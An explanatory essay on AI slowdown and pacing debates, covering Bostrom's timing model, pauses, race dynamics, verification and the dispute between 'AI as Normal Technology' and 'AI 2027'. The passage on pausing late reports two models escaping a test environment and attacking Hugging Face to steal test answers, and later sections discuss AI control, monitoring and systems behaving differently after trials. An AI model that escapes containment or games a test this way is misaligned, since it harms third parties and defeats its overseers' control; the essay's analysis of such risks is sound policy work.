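If the step risk doesn't fall, waiting slowly increases the total risk. Even with steady safety progress, nearly all the benefit of waiting is gone after 50 years. These results depend on the assumption that successfully developing superintelligence would end the other dangers. If superintelligence did not reduce the risk of nuclear war, waiting for it would not add to that risk.

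*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the same two kinds of risk and finds that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept a step risk of a few percent. It also warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks, so better safety techniques might encourage them to launch sooner.

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom finds a much larger loss from waiting because he considers only people alive now and assumes that superintelligence could cure ageing. These people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, but would live for about 1,400 years if it kept their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years.

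A terrible gamble can look attractive when judged by its average outcome. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. In some versions of the model, each additional year of life therefore counts for less than the one before, which makes the best delay longer.

The timing model treats an average of 40 remaining years of life as a constant 2.5% chance of death each year before launch. If that replaces the 0.2% in the example, a 10% step risk doesn't justify any delay, because the first year of waiting lowers the risk by one percentage point but carries a 2.5% chance of death. A 50% step risk justifies a delay of about nine years. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, and that an early launch is favoured both when safety progress is very fast, because a long wait is unnecessary, and when it is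 very slow, because a long wait is nearly useless.

The model's constant death rate exaggerates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom himself puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. That is roughly 0.75% of the world's population, less than a third of the model's rate. At 0.75% a year, the 10% step risk would justify waiting about four years instead of launching immediately.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper's position accelerationist and, in present circumstances, abhorrent. In the forum version, Bostrom acknowledges that the paper leaves out future generations and cites his own earlier work showing that even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely. For someone who gives future people full weight, the table's 0.2% loss is closer to the right figure than 2.5%.

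### Pausing late and testing

In many of the cases his paper considers, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until AGI is available and then pausing before using it widely. Researchers would then have the real system to study and could use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. The best pause often lasts from a few months to a few years.

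This resembles Amodei's view that time is worth more once there are capable models to study. But it depends on a company in a race stopping at the most valuable moment, and on researchers keeping the system contained while they study it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models. A late pause with a far more capable system would need much better containment.

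Bostrom also compares a fixed pause with a policy that responds to safety tests. In the version with tests, a system with risk *r* fails each test with probability *r*. A system with an 80% risk passes three tests in a row less than 1% of the time, so a few tests almost always expose it. But a system with a 20% risk passes all three 51% of the time, and one with a 10% risk does so 73% of the time, so three passes don't confirm that a system is safe.

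Even crude tests improve the outcome, because developers can launch sooner after repeated passes and wait longer after failures. Unlike a fixed delay, a conditional halt can respond to evidence in this way, but only if decision-makers are prepared to accept a result they don't like.

### Catching up after a pause

During a pause in training, factories can keep making chips and researchers can keep having ideas. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse give for running AI models, a laboratory could have about six times as much after a two-year pause, and progress might then jump.

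Whether this matters depends on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's speed parameter ζ. If ζ is 2, the yearly risk grows with the square of the speed, so two years of progress at normal speed carry 1² + 1² = 2 units of risk. If developers stop for a year and then make both years' progress in the next, the total is 2² = 4 units. Making the same progress at half speed over four years carries only 4 × (½)² = 1 unit. If ζ is 1, the total is the same in all three cases.

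Catch-up is therefore a good objection to a halt that ends all at once, but a weaker one to a lower rate of progress. A government could lift a pause in stages, or limit the inputs to progress as well as training runs. Lifland favours caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research. But somebody would still have to decide when to raise a cap, and companies with idle chips would press for an early increase.

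### Rivals who keep going

Axios describes the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be safer if all slowed down but none can afford to do so alone. Suppose two equal laboratories compete for a prize worth 100. If both slow down, there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe that leaves the prize worthless. If either races, the chance is 15%. A laboratory that races alone wins 90% of the time. The first laboratory can then expect:

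| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 47.5 | 8.5 |
| It races | 76.5 | 42.5 |

Each laboratory does better by racing, whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both slowed down. If racing carried more than a 47% chance of catastrophe, however, neither laboratory would gain by racing against a rival that had slowed down, so an agreement could hold. Even then, a laboratory would do worse by slowing down while its rival kept racing, because catastrophe would be just as likely as if both raced and the rival would probably win the prize. Each laboratory would therefore need good reason to believe that the other had slowed down.

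The same problem arises between countries. By Amodei's account, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese companies kept their pace, a slowdown of "a year or two" by American companies alone would erase that lead. The lead would shrink less if Chinese companies advance partly by copying American work, since they would have less to copy. Amodei would also keep export controls on advanced chips, which could slow Chinese companies while American ones took more care.

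Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it might let an authoritarian state build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race. This plan limits how much of its lead the United States could lose if negotiations failed, but the United States would have to recognize the failure within months.

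### Checking that everyone has slowed down

Some slowdowns are easier to verify than others. Large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, which outsiders can measure. A waiting period is harder to verify because a company could use the same model to fix a billing system and to improve the model's successor. Amodei says AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters training data. Inspectors would have to decide whether such routine work counts as improving a successor.

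Embedded evaluators could work inside AI laboratories, much as bank supervisors work alongside a bank's employees, and Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. They can't work inside a rival country's laboratories unless its government lets them in. "Pacing the Frontier" concedes that the necessary tools don't exist yet, so it asks for them before asking for a slowdown.

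A condition about safety is harder to verify because inspectors have to judge how dangerous a model is as well as how a company uses it. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block models but thinks contested judgments are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. A limit on computing power is easier to verify, but it isn't a direct test of safety, and a better algorithm could make the same amount of computing power more dangerous.

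### Lost benefits and self-interest

Delay postpones benefits as well as harms. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 21 million people would die during a delay of 126 days. Even if superintelligence would have saved every one of them, the delay would break even if it lowered the chance that everyone dies by about a quarter of a percentage point. In the 10% example, the first 126 days of waiting lower that chance by 0.36 points, so the delay more than breaks even, though not by much, and only because research makes AI safer in that time.

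Another reply, from the signatories of the 2025 statement, is to keep building AI tools for medicine and other specific problems while prohibiting superintelligence. This would preserve some of AI's benefits, but nobody knows how many depend on general systems.

Critics also suspect the companies' motives. Scientific American reported that Anthropic called for a global pause mechanism in June 2026, days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. Sceptics may see such warnings as a way to draw regulators' attention to the most advanced systems while the company goes on building them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy of setting an example for other companies involves racing to superintelligence, which pushes the others to race too.

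Staff at several rival companies signed the July letter, so it can't simply be a plan to help one of them. But by one count that Mowshowitz cites, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. Opponents of a slowdown also have financial interests. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

The sacrifice a measure requires of the company proposing it is better evidence of the company's motives than the timing of the announcement. By Lifland's estimates, Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout takeoff, a modest but real sacrifice while its rivals made none. Self-interest is a more serious problem when a company judges its own compliance. Anthropic set the safety standard that delayed its training run, and by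 Amodei's account Anthropic also decides whether to postpone the run further.

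## Which measures answer which arguments, and where the two kinds are confused

A waiting period between AI models could help overloaded software maintainers catch up, but it would do almost nothing for workers if machines will eventually do nearly every job more cheaply. Choosing a remedy therefore depends on sorting the dangers correctly. Sorting tests that work on hand-picked examples may fail on a list that someone else compiled for another purpose.

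A reader of AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) commented that a taxonomy has to be usable, and asked how its types "differ by mitigation tactics".

### Ten arguments from another list

| Argument | Does slowing shrink the harm? | Is the harm there after settling? | Kind of argument, and why | A measure that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | Yes, while researchers can use the time | Yes | Path-dependent at first, then end-state: AI systems with bad goals keep the power they gain | Methods for giving AI systems safe goals, ready before the systems gain power |
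| Second species | No | Yes | End-state: superior abilities bring dominance at any pace | A lasting limit on AI systems' abilities or independence |
| Loss of control via inferiority | No | Yes | End-state: AI remains the better decision-maker | Important decisions reserved for people |
| Loss of control via speed | Yes | No, if people can repair the damage | Speed: people need time to choose | Pacing, and institutions that respond faster |
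| Human non-alignment | Yes, if people use the time to agree on sharing power | Yes | Path-dependent: whoever gains great power may build a future that others reject | Checks on concentrated power |
| Catastrophic tools | Yes for rapid invention, hardly for wide access | Only if no defence works | Part speed, part end-state: new weapons arrive quickly and then stay available | Broad defences such as clean indoor air |
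| Powerful black boxes | Yes, if understanding catches up | Only if it never does | Undecided: nobody knows whether it will catch up | Research into how AI systems work, and testing in stages |
| Multi-agent dynamics | No | Yes | Mostly end-state: competition keeps rewarding harmful behaviour | Agreements that bind every competitor |
| Large impacts | Unclear | Unclear | Unsorted: size is not timing | None until somebody names a harm |
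| Expert opinion | Unclear | Unclear | Unsorted: a probability is not a cause | None by itself |

The wiki version, AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, illustrates loss of control via speed with Tetris, in which the pieces fall faster and faster until the player loses. A player who loses at high speed could have kept going at a lower one. It illustrates loss of control via inferiority with the coronation of Henry VI, a child king surrounded by far more competent advisers. Slowing events down would not have made him a better judge of their advice. The argument assumes that people, unlike a child king who grows up, will never catch up with AI.

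The catastrophic tools argument has one premise about how fast AI produces dangerous technologies and another about how many people can then use them, so each premise needs its own answer, as in the engineered pandemics argument.

The human non-alignment argument is about conflict between people's values. A utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian might agree on today's policies, but with unlimited power, one might fill the world with machines that produce pleasure, another return it to nature, and the third build magnificent churches. AI Impacts notes that AI may force people to face this conflict before they have the tools to handle it. If people would develop those tools given more time, the pace of change affects which future they get, but if no arrangement could satisfy all three, a delay only postpones the conflict.

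The "powerful black boxes" argument is hard to classify because future research will determine whether it rests on the speed of change or on where things settle. People have long used medicines without knowing how they work, and they manage the danger by testing each one on a few volunteers before giving it to millions. Slower deployment would allow similar staged testing for AI, but this is less reassuring if a system can behave well during the trial and differently afterwards.

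Multi-agent dynamics is mostly about lasting competition, but it also covers standoffs like the one between nuclear states, where a rapid shift of power can itself cause a war.

The last two arguments can't be sorted this way. "Large impacts" could refer to sudden change or to a lasting end state. "Expert opinion" rests on median estimates of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, which are often between 0.4% and 5%. An expert could arrive at 5% by worrying about speed, the end state or both, so a government can't decide what to do from the number alone.

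Counting the rows is a poor way to compare the dangers, because many of these arguments describe the same scenario in different terms. Three arguments that rest mainly on the end state do not imply three times as much risk as one that rests on speed.

### What a measure can change

Measures can slow the change, speed up the response, improve the end state or affect which of several end states the world reaches. In the flood examples, the corresponding measures would be holding back the river, buying more buses, raising the sea wall and stopping people from hastily rebuilding on the flood plain.

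Waiting periods, caps on computing power and temporary taxes on automation slow the change. They help when people are falling behind, and they have to last until people have caught up.

Governments can speed up the response by paying more people to check software flaws, detecting outbreaks earlier and expanding retraining. In the backlog model, doubling the number of dangers responders could handle each year eliminated the queue as effectively as halving the number that arrived. Governments can also add responders without a rival country's consent, which is a big practical advantage over a slowdown.

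Deleting vulnerable software features, cleaning indoor air and permanently sharing the income from machines all improve the end state. These measures are useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly, so a government can start on them without first settling that question.

Some measures, such as auditing military AI for secret loyalties or sharing access to the strongest systems, affect which end state the world reaches. They have to take effect before somebody gains enough power to ignore them.

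The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, recommends *resilience*, the capacity to deal with harm. The definition they adopt compares this to a "soft landing" after a shock. Resilience is a good answer to a speed argument, because a society that absorbs the shock can recover from it. But resilience in this sense would not be enough against a permanent fall in wages, because the harm would not pass.

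Narayanan and Kapoor's list of measures is broader than the definition. Early warning systems and more technical expertise in government would speed up the response, while promoting competition and openly available models would also affect who holds power in the end. They consider most of the list useful whatever happens with AI. The exceptions are competition and open models, which might make a superintelligence harder to control.

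In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) start instead from where they want things to settle, with people and AI coexisting in a way that leaves people with meaningful agency. They argue that building such a world requires enough stability between rival powers. That stability is partly a way to gain time to secure people's agency.

A measure can also reduce one danger by increasing another. One example is using AI to speed up institutions, which AI Impacts mentions in reply to the argument about speed.

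In the earlier example, AI cut a government's response time from 24 months to 13.2 by doing the research and drafting ten times faster. If the government also lets AI replace the consultation and the votes, making that part ten times faster too, the total falls to 2.4 months. But this further saving of 10.8 months comes from cutting people out of the decision. This almost removes the adaptation lag, and it also brings about the end state that the argument from inferiority describes.

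AI could shorten the consultation in less drastic ways, such as translating proposals or grouping a million public comments by topic. People would still make the decision, but someone would have to check that the summaries were fair.

### Arrival date, takeoff speed and adoption speed

Someone who calls AI progress "slow" could mean that human-level AI is decades away (the *arrival date*), that AI will take decades to go from human level to far beyond it (the *takeoff speed*), or that people will take decades to put AI to use (the *adoption speed*). Any one of these claims can be true without the others.

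Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the main claims about superintelligence each combine a view about the direction of AI with one about its speed and scale. Someone can therefore agree about where AI is heading and still expect it to take much longer.

A 2023 forum post, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, shows why the arrival date and takeoff speed need to be separated. It reconstructs, without fully endorsing, the case for OpenAI's Sam Altman's view that an early arrival followed by a slow takeoff was the safest combination. If AGI arrives early, the argument goes, there is less spare hardware to cause a sudden jump, and only a few companies have to coordinate. A slow takeoff then gives researchers time with very capable systems.

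A pause can therefore gain time before takeoff and lose time during it. One reader of the post guesses that a six-month pause now would shorten takeoff by about three months. The pause would then help on net if a month during takeoff is worth less than two months beforehand. Another reader guesses that, for alignment research, a month during takeoff is worth ten months beforehand. In that case, the pause would gain six early months and lose the equivalent of thirty.

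These guesses have little evidence behind them. More importantly, companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff. If the technology makes a fast takeoff unavoidable, hurrying only makes it happen sooner.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, measures takeoff by its effect on physical technology, such as batteries, robots and spacecraft. She counts progress in years at the old, human-driven pace. If AI produces ten such years every calendar year, a country with a six-month lead is five years ahead in technology. If AI produces 400, the same lead puts the country 200 years ahead, and rivals might have no defence against its weapons.

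Cotra suspects that many people who aren't worried about extinction expect AGI soon but think it will transform the world very slowly. They may disagree with much more worried people about what happens after AGI arrives, even if they agree on when it will arrive.

Adoption is hard to measure even after it has happened. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stress that having access to a tool is different from relying on it. They cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, cites a study from about the same time in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The surveys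 were probably measuring different things, since their results are so far apart.

Which adoption speed matters also depends on the danger. Employers have to reorganize their work before AI can replace many of their staff, so slow adoption protects workers. It doesn't protect a hospital from an attacker who uses AI, because the attack doesn't require the hospital to reorganize. AI laboratories are unusually good at using their own tools, so slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't prevent AI from speeding up AI research.

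### AI as a normal technology

The best-known dispute about the pace of AI is Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with *AI 2027*. In *AI 2027*, AI systems take over AI research, a superintelligence follows soon after, and the story ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to resemble electricity, which took decades to transform factories because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

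Companies have to turn AI models into products, people have to learn to use them, and organizations and laws have to change. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that each of these steps has its own speed limit, especially where mistakes can do serious harm. For instance, a commercial tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it relied partly on doctors having already responded to the illness.

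The AI Futures Project replied to six claims that it found in the essay. Only two of them are mainly about speed.

| Disputed claim | If both sides agreed about speed |
|---|---|
| Society will take up advanced AI slowly | The dispute would end |
| The outside world limits how fast AI can improve | The dispute would end |
| Superintelligence is either meaningless or impossible | They would still disagree about how capable AI can become |
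| People can control AI without aligning it | They would still disagree about whether this works on far more capable systems |
| Policymakers can give "speculative" risks less weight | They would still disagree about how to act under uncertainty |
| Nobody needs to prepare yet for what comes later | They would still disagree about how early to start |

Here, *alignment* means training an AI system to behave as people intend, and *control* means limiting the harm it can do even if that training fails. Control includes monitoring, audits and giving each system access only to what it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor think control can work without alignment and isn't especially hard.

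The AI Futures Project agrees that control is useful while AI is close to human level, and that it might work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable than that. It compares controlling a much more capable system to running a spy agency, which needs good computer security but also needs to make sure its own staff aren't working for the enemy. The dispute about control therefore depends on how capable AI will eventually become, regardless of when that happens.

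Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will greatly surpass people at most real tasks. They predict, for example, that it won't do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting elections, because so much of the result depends on chance. The AI Futures Project accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to place them at the level people have reached so far. Better methods have repeatedly improved human forecasting since the 1980s.

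Agreement about speed would affect the two sides unequally. The AI Futures Project would still worry if it came to expect superintelligence in a century, because it thinks a long wait only makes the danger "a problem for our children". Narayanan and Kapoor would have to give up more if AI moved quickly. They agreed in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint statement by both sides, that things "would not be normal at all" if, within the next decade, AI could do virtually everything top human experts do.

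But not all of their case depends on slow change. They say their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one without the other. In a 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they explain that their argument about jobs rests on slow adoption, while their argument about misuse rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Fast adoption would be evidence against the jobs argument but might not affect the misuse argument, since defenders could adopt AI quickly too.

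Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. In a note that September, he argued that people keep control partly because AI research still needs them at many points, and that fully closed-loop self-improvement could end this. He suggested regulating the closed loop itself. That concern goes beyond speed, since a slow loop without people would also leave them out of the decisions.

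The two sides also agree on more policy than you would expect from their forecasts. In the joint statement, they say that alignment is unsolved, that companies should submit to independent audits, and that present AI systems must not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons. The *AI 2027* team adds that handing over important decisions might make sense one day, after rigorous proof that the systems are safe. Someone worried about the end state would care more about whether that handover should ever happen than about when it happens.

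The Knight First Amendment Institute essay and the AI Futures Project disagree most about restricting access to powerful AI. The essay warns that restrictions might help contain a superintelligence but would also concentrate power in a few companies. Kapoor and Narayanan later estimated that restrictions could delay wide access to dangerous abilities by a few months at most. If so, restrictions would help only slightly with the speed of change and could create a lasting concentration of power. The AI Futures Project replies that it favours rules for the largest companies and treaties between countries, which would limit concentrated power as well as dangerous AI. This is a fair answer if the treaties hold, but the governments that enforce them would also gain power.

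### Four common slips

Some people who seem to disagree about AI risk hold compatible views. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other speakers and checked whether one person could hold both. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs about existential risk, but in only 37% of those about employment.

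One explanation is that the speakers were discussing different periods. An optimist who expects good jobs in 2060 can agree with a pessimist who expects ten hard years first. The low figure is only suggestive, because the study didn't sort the arguments by speed and podcast guests aren't typical of everyone in the debate. But people often answer one kind of argument with a reply that fits the other.

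Gradual change can still be dangerous, though people often assume it is safe. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay rejects a fast takeoff, and for that reason does not find it "necessary or useful to envision a world further ahead". Its reasoning is sensible. Nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have planned for computers, and if change is slow, people can prepare for the next stage when they get closer to it. Waiting works for dangers that people will still be able to fix at that point, but not if the change itself gradually removes their power to respond, as in the argument about competition between firms.

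Gradual change can also be fast, as it would be in Christiano's takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a forecast in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, without any sudden jump. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is a normal technology, because the effects may be gradual only at first.

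"We adapted before" is a good reply to many speed arguments but a weak reply to an end-state argument. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI, and they note that such a "near-total redefinition of the concept of work has happened previously". When machines took over manual labour, people moved on to operating and monitoring the machines. That history is evidence that people can change jobs given enough time, but it is much weaker evidence that there will always be jobs to change to, because earlier machines couldn't also learn the new work.

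If machines take over 100 tasks and the economy creates 100 new ones, people have as much to do as before only if machines can do none of the new tasks. If machines can immediately do 95 of them, people have only five, however quickly they retrain. To answer the end-state argument, an optimist has to explain why people would keep an advantage in some of the new work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will still need to specify what they want and oversee the results. This is a better reply than the precedent, but it depends on people remaining useful supervisors.

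Claims that AI is inevitable don't answer a speed argument. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley and argues that barriers will "only delay the inevitable, not prevent us from reaching the valley floor". A person who makes a speed argument can accept this and still ask for the delay, because it matters a great deal to the residents of the river town whether the water takes one night or two weeks to arrive.

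Barnett and colleagues' historical evidence mostly concerns whether a technology arrives. Inventors on two continents found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and two Americans filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Such coincidences suggest that one inventor's restraint makes little difference. But they don't show that governments have as little influence over timing, and Barnett and colleagues concede that delay may be possible. The American attempt to restrict strong encryption, one of their examples of failure, collapsed within five years, but five years would be a very long delay for AI.

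They also argue that delay is undesirable because full automation would bring new cures and enormous wealth. This addresses a speed argument, since it weighs the harms of waiting against its benefits. Inevitability doesn't answer an end-state argument, because a bad end state is worse if it can't be avoided.

People who want a slowdown make the opposite mistake when they treat the extra time as a solution. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized an essay by members of the *AI 2027* team. According to the summary, loss of control, too little time for policymaking, concentrated power and massive job losses "can be blunted by slowing down the timeline". Time alone directly helps only with the shortage of time for policymaking. The results for the others depend on what people do with the delay.

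The forum post on short timelines contains the same step. In its reconstruction of the optimistic case, companies slow down once a test reveals dangerous abilities, and "the time bought by this slowdown is enough" either to arrange a longer slowdown or to solve alignment well enough. Its writers admit they understand this part of the case least. Whether the time is enough depends on how hard alignment is, which can't be inferred from the length of the slowdown.

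The *AI 2027* team's own proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is more specific than the Axios summary. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement and verify that both comply, which postpones superintelligence until 2040. They spend a cautious decade solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely, while keeping the process reversible. The work on alignment and power addresses two end-state dangers that delay alone would not remove. Reversibility would let the two governments wait longer if that work is unfinished by 2040.
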